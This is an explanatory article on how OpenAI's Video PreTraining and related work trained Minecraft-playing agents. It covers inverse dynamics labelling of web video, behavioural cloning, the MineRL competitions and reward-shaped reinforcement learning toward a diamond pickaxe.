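# Learning Minecraft from internet video: Video PreTraining, MineDojo and the merging of pretraining with reinforcement learning

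## Minecraft and the two routes to general AI before June 2022

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a three-dimensional world of blocks, break blocks to collect materials, and turn the materials into tools and buildings. In June 2022 two research projects used internet video of people playing the game to train agents, programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, from the AI company OpenAI (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), taught a model to play from videos without a record of the players' keystrokes, then had it improve by trial and error. MineDojo, a project led by the chip maker NVIDIA, used narrated videos to build a score that an agent could learn from.

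These projects are of interest beyond games because they combined training methods that AI researchers had often discussed as alternatives. Some researchers expected general AI, meaning a system that can pursue many goals in many settings, to come from ever larger models trained on human-made data, while others expected it to come from agents that act, receive rewards and adjust their behavior. Minecraft was a difficult test for both methods, as a new player's first task in the game shows.

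### Getting one log

Suppose an agent is standing in front of a tree and needs a log. It plays through the native human interface, using a mouse, keyboard and on-screen menus as a person does. Twenty times a second, it receives the picture on the screen and chooses an action. The model that makes this choice is the agent's policy. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. To break the tree, the agent must hold the attack button for three seconds, or 60 attack actions in a row. If it lets go early, it has to start again.

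In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns from a reward, a number that designers assign to the outcomes they want. In Minecraft, the agent might receive 1 when a log enters its inventory and 0 otherwise. As the agent tries things, the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that came before a reward. This works only if the agent gets a reward at least occasionally. Suppose an untrained policy presses attack with probability one half in each frame and needs 60 presses in a row to get a log. As Baker and colleagues point out, the chance of 60 presses in a row is (1/2)^60, or less than one in a billion billion. At 20 frames a second, the agent would wait some 3.7 billion years on average for its first log. This calculation is simplified, since a real untrained agent may also wander off or look at the sky, but it shows the scale of the exploration problem, which is the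 difficulty of learning from reward when random actions almost never lead to one.

Behavioural cloning (BC) instead starts from recordings of people. Each recorded frame comes with the action the player took, and BC trains the policy to assign that action a high probability using only the frames up to that point. Training minimises the sum over all moments t of −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), where π is the policy, a_t the player's action and o_1 to o_t the observations so far. If the player pressed attack and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, the loss for the frame is 0.69. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01.

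These small improvements compound. A policy that presses attack with probability 0.9 in every frame gets its log in about 0.2% of attempts, and at 0.99 it succeeds in about 55%. At either level, reward arrives often enough for RL to improve the policy further. This is the reasoning behind pretraining a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on narrower data or on a reward. A policy pretrained on recordings of people farming, building and chopping starts any new task with a behavioural prior, a distribution over actions that already favours the sort of thing people do.

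### Scaling first or reward first

The best evidence for the scaling route came from language. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its kind. Its training was self-supervised: the model learned to predict the next word of a text, so the text itself supplied the answers and nobody had to label anything. The researchers then gave GPT-3 new tasks with only a description and a few examples in the prompt, and no further training. Larger versions of the model performed much better, and results sometimes approached those of systems fine-tuned for the task, though GPT-3 still struggled on some datasets. The idea that larger models and more data would lead to general AI was an extrapolation from these language results,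 and it left open how a model that predicts text would learn to act in a world.

The RL-first route had its successes in games. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a strategy game between two teams of five, by having it play 80% of its games against the latest version of itself and the rest against older versions. After ten months of training, it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, and it went on to win 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. In the same year AlphaStar, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II. However, the Dota 2 result depended on a reward and an interface that people had built by hand. Team members who knew the game wrote a reward that counted gathered resources and dead characters as well as wins, and they found these extra signals important for training. Scripts chose which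 items to buy, and the agent read the state of the game as tables of data instead of interpreting a screen.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, turned such results into a general hypothesis. A squirrel that has to keep its hunger low in a real forest needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover the ones it buried, and some social skill to keep other squirrels away from them. Pursuing one simple goal in a rich enough world therefore requires many abilities, and they conjectured that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in such a world could amount to general AI. They did not think predicting text would be enough, because people use language for a purpose, alongside gestures and actions, and meet situations that no existing body of text covers.

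The hypothesis's proponents made no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and the amount needed is what makes collecting a log in Minecraft hard. They also accepted that an agent must have some knowledge before it has any experience, as when a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. That leaves room for pretraining, which can give an agent knowledge it has not learned from reward.

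In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI raised another objection to learning from people alone. They argued that a model that only imitates cannot go far beyond the best demonstrations in its data, and that in many fields it may be impossible to collect enough good demonstrations. The two routes did not belong to entirely separate camps, though, since Christopher Berner, Scott Gray, Christopher Hesse and Ilya Sutskever co-authored both the Dota 2 paper and the GPT-3 paper.

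### Games that keep a record of every move

Two of the most famous RL systems began by copying people. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) lists AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, among the systems that used human demonstrations to initialise a policy network. AlphaStar also learned from recorded human games before RL improved it. Supporters of the RL-first view could fairly cite DeepMind's later AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing itself, without human games. But almost every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random, so self-play provides a learning signal from the start. A lone Minecraft agent hitting a tree at random has no opponent to beat, so it gets no such signal.

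AlphaGo and AlphaStar could learn by copying people because records of Go and StarCraft games include the players' actions. A Go record lists the moves, and a StarCraft replay stores each player's commands. Behavioural cloning needs this pairing of situations with actions, and Baker and colleagues count chess, Go and StarCraft as rare cases where it is available. A video of someone playing Minecraft shows a tree, then cracks in the wood, then a log on the ground, but it doesn't record which buttons the player pressed. The same is true of videos of people using Photoshop or booking a flight. The web therefore held an enormous amount of human behaviour in a form that behavioural cloning could not use. VPT trained a second model to infer the missing actions, while MineDojo took its training signal from the words that accompanied the videos.

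### The technology tree

Minecraft has no official ending to aim for, but players must progress through it in a certain order, called the technology tree. They need wood before stone, stone before iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The MineRL research competitions, which began in 2019, made obtaining a diamond a scored task in which an agent could earn each reward only once per episode.

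| Item | How a player gets it | MineRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hold attack on a tree | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from a log | 2 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks and sticks, at a crafting table | 8 |
| Stone | Mine with a wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Stone, at a crafting table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Stone and sticks, at a crafting table | 32 |
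| Iron ore | Mine with a stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in a furnace, with fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Ingots and sticks, at a crafting table | 256 |
| Diamond | Mine deep underground with an iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

A full run is worth 1,571 points, 547 of them for the steps before the diamond. The diamond pickaxe comes one step after the diamond and is not part of the MineRL task.

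Three properties made this climb hard for a learning agent. First, the task is long. Baker and colleagues found that proficient players took a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, to make their first crafting table, and more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. By comparison, Berner and colleagues put a game of Go at 150 moves. Second, the game generates new terrain for every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route and has to recognise trees, caves and ore wherever they appear. Third, the reward is sparse. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, give the wooden pickaxe as an example. An agent must make a crafting table, put it on the ground, face it and then choose the right crafting action, and it is rewarded for this only once per episode. An RL agent therefore sees very few examples of success, while a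 programmer could write the same step as a single if-then rule.

### Three years of looking for a diamond

The MineRL organisers wanted methods that needed little experience. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) complained that major RL results required ever more samples, which shut out most researchers. They offered entrants over 60 million recorded frames of human play, or about 830 hours, labelled with the players' actions. In the final round, an agent could practise for only 8 million frames, or about 110 hours. The interface was also easier than the one people use. For example, crafting was a single action that didn't require opening a menu or dragging items.

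No entrant in the 2019 MineRL competition found a diamond, but the results still help compare the two routes, because teams tried everything from pure imitation to pure RL under the same budget. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning team, which mixed human demonstrations into its agent's RL training, scored 61.61. A team that trained entirely on human recordings came second with 42.41. The third-placed team, with 40.80, pretrained its model to predict human actions and then refined it with RL, as VPT later did at a far larger scale. Of the top nine teams, the two that used no human data came last, with 8.25 and 7.87. Other differences between teams make the comparison less clear, and pretraining followed by RL did no better here than imitation alone. The ranking does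 show that RL from scratch achieved little in 110 hours.

For 2020 the organisers scrambled the observations and actions into meaningless numbers so entrants could not write knowledge of Minecraft into their programs. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that two baselines using RL alone scored 0.42 and 0.11, less than one log per episode, while two that also used demonstrations scored 2.94 and 2.39. The best valid entry that year scored 39.55, after the organisers disqualified a higher-scoring one for breaking the rules. The top score under these rules rose to 76.97 in 2021. An agent that reliably made a stone pickaxe and got no further would have scored 99.

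One entry in the 2021 contest took the language-model route. A team from the University of Geneva fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by behavioural cloning on expert play. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the version pretrained on text learned faster and scored higher than the same kind of network trained from scratch. The entry finished third with a score of 14.35, so the benefit was modest, and the team had only the small MineRL dataset to train on.

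Baker and colleagues later described the state of the art as obtaining diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, always with a simplified set of actions. That figure comes from two methods. Patil and colleagues aligned ten human demonstrations, much as biologists align DNA sequences, to find the events that successful runs had in common. They then trained a separate sub-agent for each of the 31 stretches between those events, first by behavioural cloning and then by RL. The agent mined a diamond in 0.1% of cases. If the stretches were equally hard, it would have succeeded at each about 80% of the time, because failures compound over a long chain. The other method, described by Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, trained agents on a store of human recordings and gradually dropped the imperfect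 ones. Patil and colleagues put the success rate of a later version at 0.0667%, or one episode in 1,500.

The 0.1% figure understates the best result by 2022. In 2021 MineRL added an easier track that lifted nearly all the restrictions, and agents found diamonds for the first time in the contest. The winning team's agent obtained 21 in 100 episodes. It learned by RL without imitation, but the team had designed 20 useful actions by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, written a more detailed reward, and trained for 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the limit on the stricter track. The runner-up learned to chop trees but scripted almost everything else, and found a diamond in 10% of runs. Trial and error could therefore reach a diamond if people first removed much of the exploration problem by hand.

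### OpenAI's curriculum of 2021

OpenAI's own Minecraft work instead tried to make RL explore better by choosing what the agent practised. Kanitscheider and colleagues set up a task called "Simon Says", in which the agent had five minutes to obtain an assigned item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to diamond tools. With random assignments and a reward only for the assigned item, the agent learned to obtain 17 items, all available on the surface, and then stopped improving. A bonus for each item collected for the first time in an episode raised the number to 43, but an agent assigned a difficult item could earn more by gathering easy things it already knew how to get. Restricting the bonus to items that the agent obtained less than 10% of the time removed this incentive and raised the number to about 70.

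The last improvement came from a curriculum, an automatic rule for choosing which item to ask the agent for next. For each item, the program kept two running averages of the success rate, one that reacted quickly and one that lagged. A gap between them meant that the agent's skill at that item was changing, and the program chose such items more often. It gave extra weight to changes at low success rates, so a rise from 10% to 20% counted about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%. It also counted drops in skill as well as gains. When the researchers tracked only gains, the agent periodically forgot how to find things underground while it practised on the surface. With the full method, the agent learned 82 items, including a few made of diamond.

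"Learned" here means a success rate above 5%. The researchers show only one run for each condition because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs. They published the study as unfinished work. Simplified controls also helped the agent. It had special actions for crafting, and most other choices lasted four frames. A "channel attack" action continued the attack for as long as the tool in hand required, so breaking a block could take one decision instead of the dozens in a row needed with a human player's interface.

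Eight of VPT's nine authors had worked on this study. In their next project they removed the shortcuts and gave the agent the native human interface, partly because the people in the videos used it. With that interface, RL alone could not collect even the first log.

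## How Video PreTraining learned to play from unlabelled video

Baker and colleagues wanted their agent to learn a behavioural prior from web videos of Minecraft, but the videos did not record which keys the players had pressed. They collected videos from the web, removed unsuitable footage, and paid people to play the game while software recorded their key presses. They trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on those recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They then used the IDM to label the web footage with actions and trained a policy to predict those labels.

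### Collecting 70,000 hours of clean play

The team searched for videos with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "let's play minecraft episode 1", and a few equivalents in other languages. They wanted footage close to the game their agent would play. That meant survival mode, in which players begin with nothing and must gather or make everything they need, played on a computer by one person with the standard graphics. They rejected any video whose title or description contained a term such as "playstation", "multiplayer", "timelapse" or "how to install". This left about 270,000 hours of video.

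Much of that footage was still unsuitable. Some frames showed the player's face in a corner, a channel logo or a subscribe button, and others came from a different game mode or a different game. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk service sorted 8,800 frames into clean survival play, survival play with images or text laid over it, and everything else. They could recognise survival mode by the rows of hearts and drumsticks at the bottom of the screen, which show the player's health and hunger.

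The team used these judgements to train an automatic filter. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, converted each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating groups of points, then learned to tell the clean frames from the rest. The filter checked three frames per second. The team kept videos in which at least 80% of frames passed, smoothed out isolated misjudgements by taking the median over seven neighbouring frames, and extracted the clean segments that lasted at least five seconds.

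About 70,000 hours of video remained after filtering, equal to eight years of continuous play. The researchers thought a large enough model, with enough data and computing power, would probably have learned from the unfiltered footage too, and they filtered mainly to save computation. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Baker and colleagues add that they did not tune the filter and that cleaning the data helped in their tests.

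To get true labels, the researchers had contractors install a modified version of Minecraft that saved the video and recorded every key press and mouse movement in a separate file. The contractors mostly played survival mode as they normally would, though in some sessions they had to gather as much wood as possible. They recorded 1,962 hours of play, or about one hour for every 36 hours of web footage. The players did not need to be skilled, because an inverse dynamics model (IDM) learns which keys produce which changes on the screen, and a clumsy player's recording shows that as well as an expert's.

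### Inferring the missing key presses

Predicting a player's next action is hard because it depends on what the player is planning. Someone who has just walked up to a tree might chop it, walk around it or open their inventory, and the frames so far may not show which. The next second of video makes the action much easier to identify. Cracks spreading across the wood mean the player was holding the attack button, and a grid of items filling the screen means they pressed the inventory key. A BC policy has to predict from past frames alone, since future frames don't exist yet when it plays. The IDM only labels finished videos, so it can use both past and future frames. Baker and colleagues argued that it therefore has to learn only how the game responds to the controls, which is far simpler than learning everything people might choose to do in the game.

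Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, later examined why this works, starting with mazes. If a player's position changes by (1, 0), they moved right, and if by (−1, 0), they moved left. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, learned this rule perfectly given enough examples. The same kind of classifier never learned to choose the moves perfectly, because that requires knowing the way through the maze. A larger network could learn the route, but it needed more examples than the linear classifier needed to identify moves, and the difference grew with the size of the maze.

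Randomness in human choices also favours the IDM. On an open grid with the goal in the opposite corner, going right and going down are often equally good, so a skilled player may do either from the same square. The IDM can tell which move the player made because it also sees the next square. When Morin and colleagues made their demonstrator mix the two moves more evenly, BC trained on few labels earned less reward, while the reward of a policy trained on IDM labels fell much less.

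Across 16 simple video games from the Procgen benchmark, Morin and colleagues found that training a policy on an IDM's labels beat BC on the true labels alone by orders of magnitude in nine games, and by little or nothing in the other seven. The gap tended to be larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses something, and smaller where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move it. Minecraft players fall, swim and get knocked back by monsters, so an IDM's advantage there could have been small.

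Baker and colleagues' IDM has about 0.5 billion parameters. It takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play. The team shrank each frame to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out the game's menus. The first layer combines each frame with the two before it and the two after it, and the researchers found this layer extremely important. Later layers let every frame draw on every other frame in the window. For each frame, the IDM then predicts whether each key is pressed and picks one of 11 sizes of mouse movement both horizontally and vertically.

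The IDM predicts all 128 actions in a window at once. The last frame has no later frames in the window, so the IDM predicts its action from earlier frames, much as a BC policy would. The team therefore moved the window along each video 64 frames at a time and kept only the predictions for the middle 64 frames. This gave every label they kept at least about 1.6 seconds of video on both sides, except at the very start and end of a video.

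On contractor recordings held back from training, the IDM got 90.6% of key presses right. For mouse movements its R² was 0.97, meaning its predictions explained 97% of the variation in how players moved the mouse. A BC model trained on contractor recordings needed roughly a hundred times as many hours of data to do as well at its own task.

The accuracy figures apply only to contractor play. The web videos had no true labels, so the researchers could not measure how often the IDM mislabelled them. Those videos also came from other players with different screens and settings. During training, the researchers randomly altered the colours of each clip and slightly rotated, stretched and shifted it, which may have helped the IDM cope with such differences.

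Researchers had labelled video this way before. In behavioural cloning from observation, which Faraz Torabi and colleagues introduced in 2018, an agent collects data for the IDM by acting in the environment itself, and the policy and the IDM improve together. Baker and colleagues saw that this method still suffers from the exploration problem. If the agent never reaches a furnace, the IDM never learns what using one looks like, and it mislabels furnace use in the videos. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) had already shown that a small set of labelled data could replace much of the agent's own practice. VPT used labelled recordings of human play from the start. Because the contractors had already visited most of the relevant situations in the game, the team could train the IDM once and leave it unchanged.

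### Training a policy on the labels

With the IDM's pseudo-labels, which are action labels produced by a model, the team could treat the web footage as ordinary material for behavioural cloning. For a stretch of video they solved

min over θ of Σ −log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), summed over t = 1, …, T, where a_t ∼ p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T).

This is the usual BC objective, where o_t is the picture at moment t, a_t is the action and T is the number of frames in the stretch. Training adjusts θ, the parameters of the policy π_θ, to make the sum as small as possible. VPT differs only in drawing the actions (the symbol ∼ means "drawn from") from p_IDM, the IDM's probability distribution over actions. The IDM uses all the frames up to o_T, the end of the stretch, but the policy uses only those up to o_t, so it learns to predict without the later frames what the IDM inferred with their help.

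Because the labels are sampled from the IDM's predicted probabilities, the policy also picks up the IDM's uncertainty. If the IDM gives "attack" a probability of 70% and "use" 30% in some kind of scene, the policy learns to attack in about 70% of such scenes. Random labelling errors make the policy less decisive, and consistent errors teach it the wrong action.

Morin and colleagues proved a limit on the damage from IDM errors in a simplified setting. With unlimited unlabelled video and a large enough policy, the learned policy is on average no further from the players' real policy than the learned IDM is from a perfect one. Formally, the average of KL(π* ‖ π̂) is at most the average of KL(h* ‖ ĥ), where π* is the players' policy, h* is a perfect IDM, π̂ and ĥ are the learned versions, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another.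 The limit depends on the IDM's errors on the unlabelled video, so we can't work out how tight it is for VPT from the 90.6% that Baker and colleagues measured on contractor play.

OpenAI compares this step to training a language model, with the IDM's labels taking the place of the next word in a sentence. The policy has the same design as the IDM, but without the first layer, which mixes in neighbouring frames. Like a language model, it uses only what came before, and it can also draw on earlier stretches of the same video. The main version has 0.5 billion parameters, and the team trained it on the full set of footage 30 times. Baker and colleagues called the result the VPT foundation model. It never acted in the game during this training, so it needed no reward and faced no exploration problem.

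### Doing nothing, and pressing two keys at once

Before this worked well, the researchers had to keep the policy from being idle too often. In human play the most common action is to touch nothing, which accounts for 35% of all frames. Players wait for something in the game to finish, pause to think, or get a glass of water. Early versions of the policy did nothing far more often, frequently in more than 95% of frames. Baker and colleagues do not explain the excess, but a likely cause is that the screen barely changes while a player is idle, so once the policy has done nothing, its input resembles scenes in which human players usually went on doing nothing.

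The team removed the inactive frames from the training data. They compared removing all of them, removing only runs of three or more, removing only runs of 21 or more, and removing none. Filtering generally raised the number of items the agent crafted, and removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other options. Early tests had favoured removing every inactive frame, and the team learned otherwise only after training their largest models, when they lacked the resources to repeat the work.

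Inaction also came from the way the policy chose its keys. At first the policy sampled whether to press each key independently of the others. Suppose that in some situation half of players move forward while attacking, and the other half move left while dropping an item. An independent policy can do no better than press each of these four keys half the time. It then matches one of the two human choices only one time in eight. The rest of the time it presses a combination that no player used, including no keys at all one time in 16.

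Giving every combination its own probability would fix this, but there are too many combinations. The agent has 20 buttons, and the team divided mouse movement into 11 steps horizontally and 11 vertically. The steps are fine for small movements and coarse for large ones, because the same mouse must place a cursor precisely in a crafting menu and swing the view around in a cave. In early tests, the uneven steps seemed to improve crafting. This makes 2^20 × 11², or about 127 million combinations of buttons and mouse movements. The policy's last layer produces 4,096 numbers, and connecting each of them to every combination would take about 520 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as the whole model has.

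The team reduced the number by ruling out pointless combinations. A player who presses forward and back together stays put, so these two keys have only three useful settings: forward, back or neither. The same applies to left and right, and to sprint and sneak, which gives 3³ settings for the three pairs. The nine keys that select an item, or none of them, give 10 more options. Attack, use, jump and drop can each be on or off, giving 2⁴. A further factor of 2 records whether the mouse moves at all. Opening the inventory excludes everything else and adds one more option. The total is

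3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 27 × 10 × 16 × 2 + 1 = 8,641.

Baker and colleagues print 8461, with two digits swapped. The *GROOT* paper (2023), which reuses the scheme for a later Minecraft agent, repeats the error. When the policy chooses a combination that includes mouse movement, a second output picks one of the 11 × 11 = 121 possible movements.

Policies that sampled each key independently collected and crafted similar amounts to policies that sampled keys jointly. The independent policy still did nothing in many frames, even though the team had removed every such frame from its training data. This happened only because it sampled each key separately, and the joint policy largely avoided it.

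In the joint scheme, the direction of the mouse movement still does not depend on which keys the policy chose. Baker and colleagues suggested predicting the parts of an action in sequence, each conditioned on those before it, and later game agents have done this. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) describes a Minecraft agent that predicts the keys, then the vertical camera movement, then the horizontal one. The agent in *TaskFrame* (2026) also chooses the keys it will press together one at a time, although a separate part of the model controls the camera.

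Earlier imitation work in Minecraft mostly avoided the problem by giving agents fewer choices. The agent in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) had 112 movement actions and turned its view in steps of 22.5 degrees. Steps of that size are adequate for finding a tree but far too coarse for dragging an item into a crafting slot.

### What the foundation model did in a new world

The researchers tested the foundation model zero-shot, meaning without further training for the task. They had it play 2,500 hour-long episodes of 72,000 actions each in new survival worlds. It chopped trees, then used the on-screen menus to turn the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table. RL from scratch had not managed even to chop trees. The foundation model also made sticks, hunted animals, ate berries, killed zombies at night, swam, and looted chests in villages. It had also learned pillar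 jumping, in which players climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under themselves.

It did these things much less reliably than people. The model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors averaged 5.44. It also never got past the crafting table in the technology tree, although its training videos included players using stone, iron and furnaces.

The low rate reflects the behaviour the model imitates as well as its skill. A policy trained by BC does what people tend to do in similar scenes and has no task of its own. Many of the videos show players well into a long game, who already have a crafting table and are building or exploring. A model that imitates them may wander around a new world instead of preparing to survive in it. If so, further training on the right kind of footage should bring out abilities the model already has.

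### Fine-tuning on narrower recordings

Baker and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the foundation model with BC on two smaller datasets. For the first, they selected web videos whose titles or descriptions contained phrases like "episode 1", "new world" or "from scratch", and kept only the first five minutes of each. This gave about 3,000 hours of early-game play, labelled by the IDM. For the second, they asked contractors to build a basic house from wood, sand and dirt within ten minutes of entering a new world. Many contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, which speed up the rest of the build.

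| | Early-game web video | House-building by contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | about 3,000 hours | about 420 hours |
| Source of labels | IDM | recorded key presses |
| Logs collected | 4.3 times the foundation model | 7 times |
| Planks crafted | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables made | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New abilities | none | wooden tools, stone tools |

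The early-game result fits the idea that the foundation model was partly imitating the wrong moments. The early-game footage was a subset of what the model had already trained on, so it contained little new information, yet the model crafted 5.5 times as much after training on it again. Concentrating on the start of the game made the model use its existing abilities more often but gave it no new ones.

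After fine-tuning on the house-building data, the model got further along the technology tree. To make a wooden tool, the agent has to place its crafting table and use a menu that only the table provides. Proficient players take a median of 1.2 minutes, or 1,390 actions, to make one in a new world. The fine-tuned model then mined stone with a wooden pickaxe and returned to a crafting table to make stone tools, which takes people a median of 2.3 minutes. The improvement ratios over the foundation model are so large partly because that model made very few crafting tables.

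The house-building data had true key presses as labels, its footage came from the same version of the game in which the team tested the agent, and almost every recorded player had a clear and similar goal. Each of these differences probably helped the data work so much better, but the experiment changed all of them at once, so it's hard to say how much each one mattered.

A network trained from scratch on the house-building data did far worse than the fine-tuned one, so pretraining on the web video clearly mattered for this result. When the team fine-tuned copies of the foundation model from different points in its training on the house-building data, the later copies crafted more, even though zero-shot play had stopped improving a third of the way through training. The later training was therefore useful, but its benefit only appeared in the game after fine-tuning. This was encouraging for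 the next stage of the project, which used RL to train the agent to obtain diamonds.

### How much video, how many labels and how large a model

OpenAI's central hypothesis, as it described it, concerned how best to use a small labelled dataset. One could train a policy on it directly, or train an IDM on it to label a huge quantity of free video. Baker and colleagues compared the options by training policies on amounts of data from one hour to the full 70,000. Policies given up to 1,000 hours trained on contractor recordings with true labels, while those given 5,000 hours or more trained on web video with the IDM's labels.

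Collecting, mining and crafting generally increased with more training data. Zero-shot policies made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video, which is more labelled play than the team had collected. After fine-tuning on the house-building data, the policy pretrained on the full 70,000 hours made crafting tables and wooden tools at rates orders of magnitude higher than policies pretrained on little data did, and it was the only one to make stone tools. Training on contractor play alone could not have reached this level without far more of it, so the test supports the hypothesis.

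The shape of the curve is less certain, because other things changed along with the quantity of data. The contractor recordings and web video differed in their players, images and source of labels. To save computing power, the team also used a 71-million-parameter model at every point except 70,000 hours, where it used the 0.5-billion-parameter foundation model. The jump at that point, including the appearance of stone tools, could therefore be partly due to the larger model. The researchers also ran each training setting only once, though they argue that results in this kind of training vary little between runs.

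To test how much labelled play the method needed, the team trained IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the early-game videos, and trained a new policy from scratch on each set of labels. When the IDM had trained on less than 10 hours of play, the policy crafted nothing. Policies made crafting tables only with 50 hours or more. Performance rose quickly up to about 100 hours and then levelled off, so the 1,962 hours the team used seem to have been about 20 times what it needed.

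However, the test covered only the easy part of the game. Its policies never got beyond crafting tables, so it couldn't show whether an IDM trained on 100 hours would correctly label rarer events, such as smelting iron in a furnace. Later users of the recipe have not tried to get by with so little labelled data. The company si.inc says it trained an IDM on 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings to label 11 million hours of video of people using computers.

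Baker and colleagues compared the 0.5-billion-parameter foundation model with versions of 248 million and 71 million parameters. The largest model was best at predicting the pseudo-labels on web video it hadn't seen, as experience with language models would suggest. The order was reversed when the models played the game without fine-tuning. The smallest played best and made some wooden tools, which the largest did not. After all three were fine-tuned on the house-building data, the largest model both predicted best and crafted most, followed by the middle one. The largest model had also trained for 30 passes over the data, against 15 for the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

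The researchers suspect that larger models fit the visual quirks of web video more closely, which hurts their performance on the cleaner images of the test environment. Fine-tuning on recordings from the same game engine would quickly correct the mismatch and let the larger models benefit from their better knowledge of Minecraft. As evidence, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the contractor recordings used to train the IDM, which did not overlap with the house-building data. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model did best. After only a few steps of fine-tuning, all three improved sharply and the larger ones were ahead. The researchers called this evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

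The same mismatch made progress hard to judge during training. The foundation model's loss on web video, including held-out video, fell throughout training. Its loss on the contractor recordings began to rise after seven passes over the data, normally a sign that a model is getting worse, but its item collection in the game did not decline and its results after fine-tuning kept improving. Baker and colleagues write that the weak link between loss and play often made progress "slow and hard-won". Language-model developers can learn a good deal from the loss alone, but the VPT team had to fine-tune each model and run it in the game to find out whether it had improved.

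## How reinforcement learning took the pretrained player to a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation model with RL to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of entering a new survival world, to test whether the model's behavioural prior could overcome the exploration problem on a hard task. Ten minutes is 12,000 actions through the native human interface. Contractors with the same goal succeeded in fewer than half of their 20-minute attempts.

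The agent had to climb the whole technology tree and find three diamonds near the bottom of the world, where there are monsters and lava. It could lose progress by dropping items or by dying. As in the normal game, an agent that died lost everything it was carrying and reappeared near where it had started, and the episode continued with the time that remained. To save computing power, the team used the 248-million-parameter version of the foundation model for these experiments.

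### A reward for every step

An agent rewarded only for the finished pickaxe would almost never have earned anything, so the team rewarded theirs for each item along the way. They chose the items by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. Mining the diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs. They then added coal, a fuel for the furnace, and torches, which light up caves and keep monsters from appearing.

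The items fall into four tiers with base rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and items that players usually get later are in higher tiers. The base reward is divided across the quantity of an item that a player might need. For example, the team expected a player to need 20 planks, so each of the first 20 planks earned 1/20 of a point. If each had been worth a full point, the agent could have earned 20 points from planks and only 1 from a crafting table, and it might have concentrated on planks.

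| Tier | Items, with the quantity that earns a reward | Reward for the full quantity of each item | Tier total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestones, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 | 12 |
| Diamond | 3 diamonds, 1 diamond pickaxe (more of either earn more) | 8 | 16 |

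A run that collects everything in the table and ends with one diamond pickaxe is worth 8 + 4 + 12 + 16 = 40 points. The wood and stone items plus the iron ore are worth 8 + 4 = 12, and everything through the iron pickaxe, including all the coal and torches, is worth 24. Comparing an agent's average reward with these totals shows roughly how far it got.

The list of rewarded items reflects how the researchers expected a person to play. They rewarded the agent for collecting eight logs, although five are enough, because a player might burn the extra wood or make a second crafting table. The agent rarely collected the extra logs or placed its torches. It also rarely used coal as fuel, and sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxe in the furnace instead.

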